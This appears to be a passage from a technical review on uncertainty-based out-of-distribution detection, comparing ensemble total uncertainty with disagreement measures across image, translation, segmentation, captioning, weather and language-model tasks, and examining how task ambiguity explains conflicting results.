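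A perfect model of $p(x)$ would not solve the problem either. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is OOD depends on the ratio $p(x\,|\,\text{OOD})/p(x)$, so knowing $p(x)$ alone is not enough. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD inputs follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. Scoring inputs by their improbability under the true familiar distribution gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A model with its mean far below zero fits the familiar data badly but gives 92.1%, because it flags only high values, where the OOD inputs are. The true model also flags unusually low values, nearly all of which are familiar.

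Something similar happened with real features. As Li and colleagues made a Gaussian model of ImageNet features fit the familiar images less well, it became steadily better at detecting new classes. They also tested a large image generator trained on ImageNet, using its training loss as the score. It failed badly at detecting textures but did reasonably well on iNaturalist.

Estimating the ratio itself requires some idea of what the OOD inputs will look like. Li and colleagues tried this by training a classifier on keyboards, porcupines and an "other" class made up of cups and skyscrapers. It correctly assigned bottles and cans to the "other" class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

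## The same measures on images, on translation and on tasks in between

The studies of translation and of image classification differ not only in the task but also in how they measure disagreement and how many networks they train. Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales (2021), in *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets*, removed these differences by applying the same two measures to both tasks. The contrast between images and translation is a by-product of their work, because they wanted to train a single network to imitate a whole ensemble and needed the ensemble's own detection scores for comparison.

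### Ten image classifiers and ten translation models

They trained ten ResNet-50s on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and ten large transformers for English–German translation, which choose each token from a vocabulary of 40,000. They computed total uncertainty and RMI for both ensembles.

Three of the four image sets show objects from the classes the network was trained on. ImageNet-C consists of ordinary test images with added noise, blur and other corruptions, and its result is an average over all levels of severity. ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions of the objects, such as drawings. ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that networks tend to misclassify. A single network labels 76% of ordinary test images correctly, but only 39% of ImageNet-C, 35% of ImageNet-R and 4% of ImageNet-A. The fourth set, ImageNet-O, shows things outside the trained classes.

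The text sets resemble those of Malinin and Gales: shuffled English, transcripts of read speech, and German and French news sentences. The translation models receive the transcripts as text, so this is not a test of speech recognition. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

| OOD input | One network's entropy | Total uncertainty | RMI | RMI minus total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-O | 50.7 | 54.6 | 62.7 | +8.1 |
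| ImageNet-A | 85.8 | 88.8 | 86.7 | −2.1 |
| ImageNet-C | 79.9 | 82.0 | 77.5 | −4.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 83.0 | 86.1 | 84.1 | −2.0 |
| Shuffled English | 80.7 | 83.7 | 97.4 | +13.7 |
| Speech transcripts | 73.7 | 67.8 | 73.7 | +5.9 |
| German text | 32.8 | 39.5 | 82.4 | +42.9 |
| French text | 27.1 | 25.0 | 73.6 | +48.6 |

The conflict between text and images remains. RMI detects shift better than total uncertainty on all four text sets but worse on three of the four image sets. The exception is ImageNet-O, a set chosen to make networks overconfident, where RMI does better and total uncertainty is barely better than guessing.

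RMI does only 2 to 4.5 points worse than total uncertainty on images, but up to 49 points better on text. On ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, it does about a point better than a single network's entropy, whereas MI did worse than a single network on average in Xia and Bouganis's test. These image results therefore show that disagreement is a slightly worse detector than total uncertainty, but still a useful one.

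RMI's success on the speech transcripts is weaker than its lead over total uncertainty suggests. It scores 73.7%, the same as the average for a single network's entropy, so someone with one model would gain nothing by adding the other nine. RMI leads only because averaging ten models made total uncertainty worse at detecting this text.

The same pattern appears in the networks that Ryabinin and colleagues trained to imitate an ensemble. Each learns to reproduce the spread of the ensemble's predictions as well as their average, so a single network gives both scores. RMI again trails total uncertainty by 2 to 3 points on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. On French text, RMI scores 60.1% against 15.9% for total uncertainty, averaged over five training runs. These results make it less likely that the contrast is an accident of how ten particular networks differed, but they are not independent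 confirmation, because these networks imitate the same ensembles.

### Which explanations this makes unlikely

The choice between MI and RMI does not explain the conflict by itself. Xia and Bouganis tested only MI, while Malinin and Gales got their best translation results with RMI. But this comparison uses RMI on both tasks, and the results still point in opposite directions. MI also beat total uncertainty on all four of Malinin and Gales's English–German sets.

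Ensemble size can't be the whole cause of the conflicting results either. The earlier image ensembles were smaller than Malinin and Gales's translation ensembles, but here the image and translation ensembles both have ten members. Differences between laboratories can't explain the conflict, since the same three people report both results. Two of them had argued for measuring disagreement, so they had no obvious motive to make that approach look bad on images.

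Each of these factors could still affect the size of the gap, and the image and translation experiments differ in many ways that remain confounded. The image classifiers are convolutional networks trained on photographs, while the translation models are transformers trained on text, and the training procedures differ too. The shifts also have little in common. For example, no image set corresponds to giving an English–German model a French sentence, which the model can copy into its output. A classifier also makes one prediction per image, while the translation score averages over many tokens.

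### Does a larger vocabulary explain it?

Ryabinin and colleagues suggest two explanations for the larger gap in translation. One is that a translation model has 40,000 classes to choose from instead of 1,000. The other is that it produces a sequence, so its entropy may be high whether or not the input has shifted.

There is some mathematical support for the first. The maximum entropy is $\ln K$, which is 6.9 nats for 1,000 classes and 10.6 for 40,000. MI has another limit that doesn't depend on the classes at all. Mutual information is symmetric, so MI is also the amount that the predicted label reveals about which of the $M$ members made the prediction. Nobody can learn more than $\ln M$ nats about a choice among $M$ equally likely members, and therefore

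$$\text{MI} \le \min(\ln K,\ \ln M).$$

With ten members, MI cannot exceed 2.3 nats in either task. A larger vocabulary therefore leaves more room for entropy on familiar inputs without leaving any more for MI. (RMI has no such limit.)

But a larger vocabulary need not raise a model's entropy much. Suppose the model gives one class a probability of 0.99 and spreads the remaining 0.01 evenly over the others. Its entropy is 0.125 nats with 1,000 classes and 0.162 with 40,000, a difference of only 0.037 nats. If it instead splits its probability equally between two good words, the entropy is 0.693 nats, however many bad words the vocabulary contains. High entropy on familiar inputs therefore comes from having several good answers, and a large vocabulary may contain only one.

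### Does producing a sequence explain it?

The argument about sequences has the same weakness, because the token-averaged score already divides by length. A model that gives the right word 99% probability at every step has the same average entropy after 50 words as after 5, even though there are far more possible outputs. Having many possible sequences makes the average high only if the model is unsure which to produce.

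Sequential output alone does not seem to give disagreement a clear advantage. Speech recognisers also produce their output one token at a time, but disagreement had no clear advantage in Malinin and Gales's speech recognition test. In Vazhentsev and colleagues' summarisation tests, MI seldom beat token-averaged total uncertainty.

Total uncertainty can also work well in translation. In *Shifts*, a benchmark of distribution shifts in industrial services, Malinin, Band and colleagues trained an ensemble of three English–Russian transformers on mostly formal text and tested it on Reddit posts. Their score was the average negative log-probability of the ensemble's translations, a form of total uncertainty. It separated the posts from news articles with an AUROC of 80.1%, compared with 79.2% for a single model. They report no disagreement score for this task, so the result can't show which kind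 of score is better, but it does show that entropy-like scores can be informative even when the output is a sentence.

A narrower version of the idea still holds, because some failures are only possible for models that condition on their own earlier output. Once a translation model starts copying a French sentence, the copied words make further copying more likely, and its confidence can keep rising. This would explain why total uncertainty is so poor at detecting foreign text in particular, but not why disagreement should work better for sequences in general.

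### Segmentation: an image in, thousands of labels out

Segmentation lets us consider the kind of input separately from the form of the output. The network receives an image and assigns a class to every pixel, so it has an enormous number of possible outputs. But there are usually few classes to choose from, and the networks considered here label all the pixels at once instead of one after another.

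Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *ValUES*, tested ensembles of five such networks on three shifts. For street scenes, they trained on images from the video game GTA V and used real photographs from the Cityscapes collection, which has the same 19 classes, as OOD inputs. In the other two tests, the networks had to outline a nodule in CT scans of the lungs. One test used solid or partly solid nodules as the familiar inputs and non-solid nodules as the OOD inputs. The other used benign nodules as familiar and malignant ones as OOD.

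A segmentation network gives an uncertainty score for every pixel, and these thousands of scores must be combined into one. Kahl and colleagues summed them over the whole image, summed them within the most uncertain small patch, or averaged only those above a threshold. They used the whole-image sum only for street scenes, because in the lung scans it mainly reflected the size of the nodule. The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over three runs.

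| Shift | How pixel scores are combined | Total uncertainty | Average member entropy | MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game to street | Most uncertain patch | 33 | 29 | 91 |
| Game to street | Sum over image | 72 | 67 | 90 |
| Nodule texture | Most uncertain patch | 55 | 49 | 65 |
| Nodule texture | Scores above threshold | 66 | 53 | 72 |
| Nodule malignancy | Most uncertain patch | 91 | 89 | 89 |
| Nodule malignancy | Scores above threshold | 72 | 53 | 75 |

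Disagreement has as large an advantage on the street scenes as on French text, even though the inputs are images, the networks are mostly convolutional, the classes are the same as in training, and the output isn't sequential. So none of these features is enough to make disagreement a poor detector, and its advantage doesn't require a large vocabulary.

Kahl and colleagues deliberately made the street scenes ambiguous by randomly relabeling objects in five classes. A car, for example, was labeled "car" two thirds of the time and a second kind of car otherwise. Even a perfect network would have an entropy of 0.64 nats at every pixel of a familiar car, which adds up to 64 nats over a patch of 10 by 10 pixels. The most uncertain patch of an ordinary game scene therefore has very high entropy before any shift occurs, while its MI can be zero. The result doesn't show that disagreement would detect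 shift better than entropy on street scenes with ordinary labels.

The lung scans are naturally ambiguous, and the four people who annotated each nodule often drew its border differently. MI's advantage is much smaller on these scans. For the shift in texture, MI leads by 10 or 6 points, depending on how the pixel scores are combined, but the test has only 20 OOD nodules, and the 6-point lead is about as large as the variation between runs. For the shift in malignancy, MI is 2 points behind with one way of combining the scores and 3 points ahead with the other.

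Combining the scores differently changes the result for total uncertainty on the street scenes from 33% to 72%, which is more than the gap between most detectors in this literature. Total uncertainty on French text was similarly sensitive to the division by length. In both cases the disagreement score changed much less. When an output has many parts, total uncertainty can therefore fail because of how their scores are combined, which can't happen with a single label. Disagreement scores aren't always this stable, though, since the choice of method changes MI by 14 points on malignant nodules.

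How well MI detects shift also depends on how the differing predictions are produced. When Kahl and colleagues replaced the ensemble with dropout, MI's detection score on the street scenes fell to 46% with the patch method and 51% with the sum, no better than guessing. When they used one network's predictions on flipped and noisy copies of the image, MI scored 93% and 94%, slightly better than with the ensemble.

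Unknown objects in street scenes would be a closer parallel to the new classes in Xia and Bouganis's test. Galesso, Bravo and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Contextual Diversity for Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection*, try to find the pixels that belong to such objects. They add several output layers to one network, each using a different amount of the surrounding scene, and expect these layers to disagree about an unknown object. But they score each pixel by the entropy, highest probability or highest logit of the averaged prediction, so their results don't show how well disagreement alone detects unknown objects.

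Their comparison of ordinary ensembles does resemble the image classification results. On simulated street scenes, with entropy as the score, using five networks instead of one raised the area under the precision-recall curve, a metric suited to rare targets, from 11.9% to 13.4%. A single network scored by its highest logit reached 13.6%. As with the energy score, using a better score for one network helped at least as much as adding four networks. Galesso and colleagues also show a false alarm that occurred because the output layers disagreed on an ordinary street sign.

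### Captioning: an image in, a sentence out

An image captioning model takes in a picture, like an image classifier, and produces text, like a translation model. In *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, Xiao and Wang (2021) measured both kinds of uncertainty in captions, using five-member ensembles of four model designs, to detect hallucination, where a caption mentions something the picture doesn't show. All their pictures come from the same collection as the training data, so the experiment contains no deliberate shift.

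MI correlated more strongly with hallucination than average member entropy did in all four designs. Both correlations were weak, at 0.27 to 0.36 for MI and 0.13 to 0.30 for average member entropy. In the simplest design the difference was negligible (0.313 against 0.299).

Xiao and Wang then used uncertainty to change the captions. At each step of beam search, they subtracted a penalty from the log-probability of every partial caption $y$:

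$$\text{score}(y) = \ln P(y\,|\,x) - \lambda\,u(y\,|\,x)$$

Here $u$ is the accumulated uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. With MI as the penalty, the share of hallucinated objects in one design's captions fell from 5.5% to 3.6% at the highest strength, and 4.6% of the captions became generic. With average member entropy as the penalty, the share fell only to 4.1%, and 28.4% of captions became generic remarks such as "there is no image here to provide a caption for". Penalising MI also preserved caption quality better than penalising total uncertainty.

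In translation, by contrast, total uncertainty was the better guide to bad outputs. Ryabinin and colleagues found this again, with prediction rejection ratios of 30.2% for total uncertainty and 26.0% for RMI. But the tests aren't equivalent, because a hallucinated object is a specific factual mistake, while the translation tests count any departure from a reference sentence. The captioning correlations also compare MI with average member entropy rather than total uncertainty.

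Shalev, Shalev and Keshet (2022), in *A Baseline for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples in Image Captioning*, tested distribution shift with corrupted pictures and pictures of unknown objects. They found that the probability a model gives its own caption is effective for rejecting such pictures. This score is the captioning counterpart of whole-sequence total uncertainty. The result is further evidence that a model that writes sentences can still become less confident when its input is unfamiliar.

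### Weather: one label, but no image

The weather task in the Shifts benchmark has the opposite combination, a single label as output and no image as input. Malinin and colleagues used 123 measurements and forecast values to predict the type of precipitation at a given place and time. The training data come from tropical, dry and mild climates between September and early April. The ensemble's accuracy falls from 68% to 47% on the OOD data, which come from snowy and polar climates between May and July.

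The table compares AUROC for two tasks, in per cent. The second is to predict the air temperature.

| Score | Precipitation type | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Total uncertainty | 66.8 | 66.0 |
| MI | 83.4 | not applicable |
| RMI | 83.7 | not applicable |
| Variance of the members' mean predictions | not applicable | 78.3 |
| EPKL | 83.6 | 79.9 |

For temperature, each model predicts a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$, and variances replace entropies in the split:

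$$\underbrace{\sigma^2_{\text{total}}}_{\text{total uncertainty}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2}_{\text{average member variance}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m - \bar\mu)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

Suppose two models both predict 5 °C for a familiar place with changeable weather, each with a variance of 16. For an unfamiliar place, they predict 3 °C and 7 °C, each with a variance of 9. Total uncertainty is 16 for the familiar place and 13 for the unfamiliar one, while disagreement is 0 and 4, so only disagreement correctly ranks the unfamiliar place higher.

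The 17-point advantage on precipitation is strong evidence that neither of Ryabinin and colleagues' conjectures is a complete explanation. In this task the model picks one of a handful of answers, with no sequence and no large vocabulary. As in translation, total uncertainty was slightly better than disagreement at finding the model's errors.

However, each of the ten models is a large set of decision trees, not a neural network. Training adds the trees one at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Trees treat unfamiliar values differently from networks because their predictions stay constant beyond the last threshold in the training range. Abe and colleagues restricted their negative conclusion to large neural networks, so the weather result doesn't contradict it. But MI had a smaller advantage with neural networks on the intensive-care records, which are also a table of measurements.

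The benchmark's remaining task is predicting where a vehicle will go in the next five seconds. Malinin and colleagues trained on roads in Moscow and tested on roads in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor. Their uncertainty scores detected the change hardly better than chance, at 51% to 53%, and five models did no better than one. Malinin and colleagues suggest that the future is too uncertain in every location, since a driver at a junction may turn either way. If so, disagreement between the models ought to help, but the main results don't separate it from total uncertainty.

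### What the form of the output predicts

The table collects the comparisons, with AUROC in per cent. Two values in a cell correspond to the two ways of combining pixel scores.

| Task | Input | Output | Total uncertainty | Disagreement | Does disagreement win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A, C and R | Image | One label | 82 to 89 | 78 to 87 | No |
| ImageNet-O | Image | One label | 55 | 63 | Yes |
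| English–German translation | Text | Sequence | 25 to 84 | 74 to 97 | Yes |
| Speech recognition, noisier readings | Audio | Sequence | 77 | 77 | No |
| Street scenes | Image | Label per pixel | 33, 72 | 91, 90 | Yes |
| Nodule texture | CT scan | Label per voxel | 55, 66 | 65, 72 | Yes |
| Nodule malignancy | CT scan | Label per voxel | 91, 72 | 89, 75 | Mixed |
| Precipitation type | Measurements | One label | 67 | 84 | Yes |
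| Temperature | Measurements | One number | 66 | 80 | Yes |
| Captioning, Xiao and Wang | Image | Sequence | No shift tested | No shift tested | Unknown |
| Vehicle motion | Road scene | Path | 51 to 53 | Not separated | Unknown |

The form of the output is a poor predictor of which measure detects shift better. Among tasks that output one label, disagreement does worse on most of the photographs and better on precipitation. Among tasks that output a sequence, it does better in English–German translation and equally well in speech recognition. The type of input is no better a predictor, since disagreement does worse when a network classifies photographs but better when it segments street scenes.

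Total uncertainty's own score is a better guide to whether disagreement will beat it. In every comparison in the table where total uncertainty scores below 75%, disagreement scores higher. Above 75%, disagreement mostly loses or ties, with shuffled English as the clear exception. Some of this pattern is unavoidable, because a score of 33% is easy to beat and a score of 91% is not. The pattern also fails in Fathullah and colleagues' Reddit tests, where total uncertainty scored below 75% and MI was still slightly worse.

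In the two cases where the measures differ most, total uncertainty fails because it is already high on the familiar street scenes with renamed classes and low on the unfamiliar French text.

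## How much ambiguity the task itself contains

Total uncertainty failed on the street scenes with renamed classes, which suggests that the findings may conflict because translation is a much more ambiguous task than labelling photographs. If disagreement is unaffected by ambiguity, it should detect shift much better than total uncertainty in translation but hardly better on photographs.

### An example with two members

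Suppose an ensemble of two members sorts inputs into two classes. A share $p$ of the familiar inputs is ambiguous, and on these both members give each class a probability of 0.5. On the other familiar inputs, both members are certain of the right class. On every OOD input, one member gives the first class a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. Uncertainty values are in nats.

| Input | Total uncertainty | Average member entropy | MI |
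|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and clear | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Familiar and ambiguous | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| OOD | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |

MI is higher on every OOD input than on any familiar one, so its AUROC is 100% whatever the value of $p$. Total uncertainty ranks the OOD inputs above the clear ones but ties with the ambiguous ones, and a tie counts as half a success:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{total}} = (1-p)\times 1 + p\times\tfrac{1}{2} = 1 - \frac{p}{2}$$

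If 5% of the familiar inputs are ambiguous, total uncertainty scores 97.5%, 2.5 points below MI. If 60% are ambiguous, it scores 70%, 30 points below MI.

Ambiguity hurts FPR@95 even more. If 5% of familiar inputs are ambiguous, the detector can reject all of them along with every OOD input and still accept the other 95%, so FPR@95 is zero. If 20% are ambiguous, it has to accept three quarters of them to reach 95%. If it breaks ties at random, it also accepts three quarters of the OOD inputs, while a detector using MI still accepts none.

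The degree of ambiguity matters as well as its frequency. In translation, a familiar sentence with five equally good next words has a total uncertainty of 1.61 nats, above the OOD input's 0.693. If all the ambiguous inputs were like this, total uncertainty would rank them above the OOD inputs instead of tying with them. Its AUROC would then be $1-p$, or 40% when 60% of the familiar inputs are ambiguous.

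All of this assumes that OOD inputs make the members disagree. If both members confidently gave the same wrong answer to every OOD input, MI would be zero everywhere and detect nothing, however ambiguous the familiar inputs were. So ambiguity can explain why total uncertainty does badly on a task, but not why disagreement does well.

### The prediction for images

In *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, Malinin and colleagues predicted that total uncertainty and disagreement should detect OOD inputs almost equally well when the familiar data contain little ambiguity. They expected separating data uncertainty from knowledge uncertainty to be more useful on harder tasks with more data uncertainty. Two of them published the translation results, which fit this explanation best, the following year.

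Malinin and colleagues built ambiguity into their spiral data by making the points noisier towards the ends of the three arms, so that the classes overlap in places. A single network mislabels 13.2% of the test points on average, and an ensemble of 100 still mislabels 12.4%. The small improvement suggests that most of the errors come from the overlap, although mistakes that all the networks share for other reasons would also remain in the ensemble. In the overlap, total uncertainty should be high and mutual information low. Malinin and colleagues show this with plots but give no detection scores for the spirals.

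They then trained 100 VGG-16 networks on each of three sets of small photographs, which they describe as having little data uncertainty. They also trained single networks to imitate each ensemble, including the spread of its predictions. The OOD sets are LSUN (a collection of scenes) and whichever of the other photograph sets was suitable. The table gives AUROC as a percentage.

| Familiar data | OOD data | Ensemble, total | Ensemble, MI | Imitating network, total | Imitating network, MI |
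|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 94.5 | 94.4 | 91.5 | 92.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 91.8 | 91.4 | 88.6 | 88.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 82.4 | 88.4 | 80.6 | 83.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 76.6 | 81.7 | 74.4 | 77.2 |
| TinyImageNet | LSUN | 69.7 | 69.3 | 69.6 | 70.4 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 75.2 | 78.8 | 74.8 | 76.7 |

The CIFAR-10 results fit the prediction well. The ensemble does better with total uncertainty on both OOD sets, but by less than half a point. The imitating network does better with MI in all six rows, though on CIFAR-10 the difference is within the variation between training runs. When Malinin and colleagues added CIFAR-100 images to its training data, total uncertainty did slightly better in both CIFAR-10 rows.

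MI may be the better score for the imitating network because of how that network represents the ensemble. It uses a Dirichlet distribution, which describes a spread of class probabilities with one number per class. Malinin and colleagues suspect that a Dirichlet can't reproduce the ensemble's predictions exactly and makes them look more spread out, especially on OOD images. A better result for MI with the imitating network is therefore weak evidence about disagreement between real ensemble members.

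On CIFAR-100, the ensemble's MI is 5 to 6 points better than its total uncertainty. Ambiguity can explain this only if CIFAR-100 is considerably more ambiguous than CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes, and a single network's error rate is 30%, compared with 8% on CIFAR-10, but errors can come from missing knowledge as well as from ambiguity. The error rate on TinyImageNet is even higher, at 42%, and there MI is better than total uncertainty on one OOD set and slightly worse on the other.

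In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) used the same pairing of CIFAR-100 with TinyImageNet. With five wide ResNets, they found no advantage for MI, which scored 82.8% against 83.0% for total uncertainty. Across the five network designs they tried, MI ranged from 2.4 points below total uncertainty, with VGG-16, to 3.9 points above it, with ResNet-50. The images were equally ambiguous each time, so although some designs may reflect that ambiguity in their predictions more than others do, something other than the data must be contributing to the difference.

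Their CIFAR-10 results again support the prediction. Total uncertainty and MI differ by less than one point on each OOD set (house numbers, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet), and MI does better only on TinyImageNet.

### Digits made ambiguous on purpose

CIFAR-10 classification and translation differ in nearly every way, so a cleaner test would add ambiguity to a single dataset. Mukhoti and colleagues did this with handwritten digits. To make their dataset, Dirty-MNIST, they used a generative network to blend pairs of digits into images that could be either, gave these images several plausible labels, and mixed them with ordinary digits in equal numbers.

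They then used the entropy of a single network to try to tell these familiar digits from pictures of clothing. Three network designs scored between 83% and 84% AUROC, because the entropies of the clothing pictures overlapped with those of the ambiguous digits. The clothing pictures themselves were not hard to recognise as unfamiliar, since a score based on how common an image's internal features were in the training data reached 99.9% for one of the three designs.

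These scores show how ambiguity affects entropy, but they don't include ensemble disagreement. The evidence on disagreement comes from active learning, where the task is to choose which images to label next. Labelling an ambiguous digit teaches the model little, so a good score should rank such images below those the model has not learned to classify.

Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 labelled digits and repeatedly added the five images with the highest uncertainty until they had 300. The pool held 1,000 ordinary digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. An ensemble of three networks learned faster when images were selected by mutual information than by total uncertainty. A single network never exceeded about 50% accuracy when images were selected by the entropy of its predictions, but it reached 70% with 240 labels when they were selected by how unusual their features were.

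When the pool held only ordinary digits, the difference between the ensemble's two scores was smaller: it reached 90% accuracy with 155 labels using MI and 185 using total uncertainty.

This is good evidence that MI can ignore ambiguity when a task contains a lot of it. It is weaker evidence that MI detects distribution shift, because every image in the pool was a digit of a familiar kind. A score can do well on this test by passing over ambiguous images, even if it would not flag a picture of a shoe.

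Mukhoti and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why researchers had mostly preferred total uncertainty. Standard image benchmarks are curated and contain few ambiguous pictures, so the weakness of total uncertainty rarely shows. In their review of how researchers had scored OOD inputs, which they don't claim is complete, only two of ten papers had tried MI with deep ensembles, and Malinin and Gales co-wrote both. The popularity of entropy was therefore partly a matter of habit when the review appeared, and few people had compared it with disagreement.

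### Speech against translation

Malinin and Gales apply the explanation to their own results, in which disagreement helped with translation but had no clear advantage in speech recognition. They argue that a recording contains far more information than a written sentence, because it also carries the speaker's voice, the background noise and the recording conditions. This leaves little doubt about the correct transcript, so total uncertainty is low on familiar speech and has room to rise on unfamiliar speech.

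Malinin and Gales's results are consistent with translation being more ambiguous than speech recognition. Their ensembles' average negative log-probability per token of the reference output was 1.33 for English–German translation, 1.04 for English–French and 0.20 for clean speech. The paper uses natural logarithms, so these correspond to typical probabilities of 26%, 35% and 82%. The translation models often gave most of their probability to words other than the reference translator's, as we would expect if many of those words are also good. These figures reflect missing knowledge as well as ambiguity, and the speech and translation models divide text into different tokens, so only the large difference between the tasks is informative.

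Ambiguity could also explain why weighting the hypotheses more evenly helped detection only in translation. Malinin and Gales suggest that a sentence can have several equally good translations, whereas a recording has only one correct transcript and the competing hypotheses are mostly mistakes.

The comparison between the two languages is less supportive. English–French translation seems to be the less uncertain task, so disagreement should have a smaller advantage there. RMI's lead over total uncertainty is smaller for French on shuffled English (6 points instead of 14), but larger on spoken English (14 points instead of 6). The French models also had much more training text, which might affect the result by changing how much knowledge they lack.

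Total uncertainty could also work well in speech because the input is richer, which is a separate matter from ambiguity. A recogniser receives the noise or unfamiliar accent directly, and Malinin and Gales note that its predictions naturally become less certain in such conditions. A translation model receives only a string of tokens and may copy French words very confidently. The two tasks therefore differ both in how uncertain the models are on familiar inputs and in how they react to unfamiliar ones, and comparing the tasks can't separate these effects.

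### Ambiguous questions for language models

Recent work on large language models tests part of the explanation on tasks with even more ambiguity. These studies mostly examine whether uncertainty scores identify wrong answers, not shifted inputs, but the problem is similar because a correct answer to an ambiguous question may get the same score as a mistake. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, found that current scores work well on unambiguous questions but become almost random on ambiguous ones. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), adding information about a question's ambiguity made errors easier to predict for every model, dataset and uncertainty measure tested.

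However, ambiguity does not always raise a model's uncertainty. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compares questions that have several correct answers with questions that are unclear. When several answers are correct, as in the two-member example, the model spreads its probability over them, and its uncertainty on correct answers rises towards its uncertainty on wrong ones. When the question itself is unclear, the model often settles on one reading, so its uncertainty stays low. Asking it repeatedly doesn't reveal the ambiguity, because its answers keep following the same reading.

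*MAQA* (2024) similarly found that the AUROC of uncertainty scores fell much more when questions went from having one answer to several than when they went from clear to ambiguous. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) argues that variation in a model's answers can be a misleading sign of ambiguity. For example, a model asked who won "the championship" in 2024 can assume a particular sport and give the same answer every time, even though the question doesn't say which championship. The paper proposes measuring the range of plausible readings of the question instead.

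Ambiguity makes total uncertainty worse at detecting shift only if the model spreads its probability on ambiguous inputs. Translation models probably do this, because a large corpus contains many sentences that different people have translated in different ways. Image classifiers are usually trained with one label per image, even when two would be correct. They can still learn that two kinds of image are hard to tell apart, but they may be confident about some pictures that people find ambiguous.

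### How ambiguous the photographs are

We can measure the ambiguity of a photograph by asking many people to label it. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 labels for the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, about 51 per image, from people who chose among the ten classes. They picked CIFAR-10 partly because people disagree more about its tiny images than about sharp photographs of clearly distinct things, which they rarely mislabel.

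Even so, people mostly agreed. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) turns the same judgments into a label uncertainty score and finds that more than 80% of the images score below 0.1, which suggests the original labels are usually adequate. If all the remaining images, at most a fifth of the total, were as ambiguous as those in the two-member example, total uncertainty would trail MI by up to ten points. The real effect should be much smaller, because many of those images are probably only mildly ambiguous. If 5 of 51 people choose a second label, the entropy of their answers is 0.32 nats, less than half the total uncertainty of the OOD input in the example. Some of the disagreement must also come from careless clicks by people working quickly.

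CIFAR-10 therefore seems unambiguous enough for the explanation to predict a near-tie, which both Malinin and colleagues and Mukhoti and colleagues found. But Peterson and colleagues also report that ordinary classifiers don't reproduce human uncertainty on their own, so human labels may show more ambiguity in the images than the networks' entropy reflects.

ImageNet is harder to call unambiguous, because many of its photographs contain several objects. Mucsányi and colleagues measured each image's ambiguity by the entropy of the labels that several annotators gave it. For almost all of their methods, the best uncertainty score had a rank correlation of 0.37 to 0.46 with this measure. The networks' uncertainty is therefore related to real ambiguity, though much of it must have other causes.

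The same experiment casts doubt on the idea that disagreement ignores ambiguity. The correlation of up to 0.45 that Mucsányi and colleagues consider inevitable is between this human measure and disagreement, which they measure with the Bregman decomposition, an alternative to MI. It is about as high as that of the best uncertainty scores. So disagreement on ImageNet tends to be higher on images that people find ambiguous, whereas in the two-member example it is zero on all of them. Disagreement should therefore lose some of its theoretical advantage on real photographs.

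### Why a lack of ambiguity doesn't make disagreement worse

If the familiar inputs contain no ambiguity and the OOD inputs make the members disagree, total uncertainty and MI both detect shift perfectly. Curating a dataset can therefore remove MI's advantage, but curation alone doesn't explain why MI would do clearly worse, as Xia and Bouganis found on ImageNet. Mukhoti and colleagues state that total uncertainty can separate familiar and OOD inputs better than MI on curated data, but their argument supports only the claim that it can do as well. When average member entropy is zero on every input, total uncertainty equals MI, so the two scores rank inputs identically.

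For total uncertainty to win, average member entropy has to be higher on OOD inputs than on familiar ones. To include this in the example, let a share $s$ of the OOD inputs split the members as before. On a share $r$, both members are unsure and give each class 0.5. On the remaining OOD inputs, both members confidently agree. The familiar inputs are unchanged. Counting ties as half gives

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{total}} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{s + r - p}{2}, \qquad \text{AUROC}_{\text{MI}} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{s}{2},$$

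and so

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{MI}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{total}} = \frac{p - r}{2}.$$

MI detects OOD data better than total uncertainty does if the share of familiar inputs that are ambiguous is larger than the share of OOD inputs on which both members are unsure. Suppose 5% of familiar inputs are ambiguous, the members disagree on 70% of OOD inputs, and both are unsure on another 20%. MI then scores 85% and total uncertainty scores 92.5%. If none of the familiar inputs were ambiguous, total uncertainty's lead would grow from 7.5 points to 10.

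The loss of nearly five points that Xia and Bouganis report would require $r$ to exceed $p$ by about ten percentage points. Real scores take many values instead of three, so this is only a rough guide to the size of the effect. Their FPR@95 results are even harder to explain by ambiguity alone. In the original example, ambiguity above 5% quickly ruins total uncertainty on this metric and leaves MI unaffected, but on ImageNet MI accepts far more of the OOD images than total uncertainty does.

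The amount of ambiguity also can't explain why the better score changes from one OOD set to another. Each ensemble is tested on the same familiar images in every comparison, so $p$ is fixed. Yet Ryabinin and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers detected ImageNet-O better with disagreement and corrupted photographs better with total uncertainty. Mukhoti and colleagues also found that MI was 4 to 6 points better than total uncertainty on ImageNet-O for three network designs, although neither score was much better than guessing. The OOD sets differ in how the networks respond to the unfamiliar images, including how often all the networks give uncertain predictions.

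## Whether unfamiliar inputs make each model less sure or more sure

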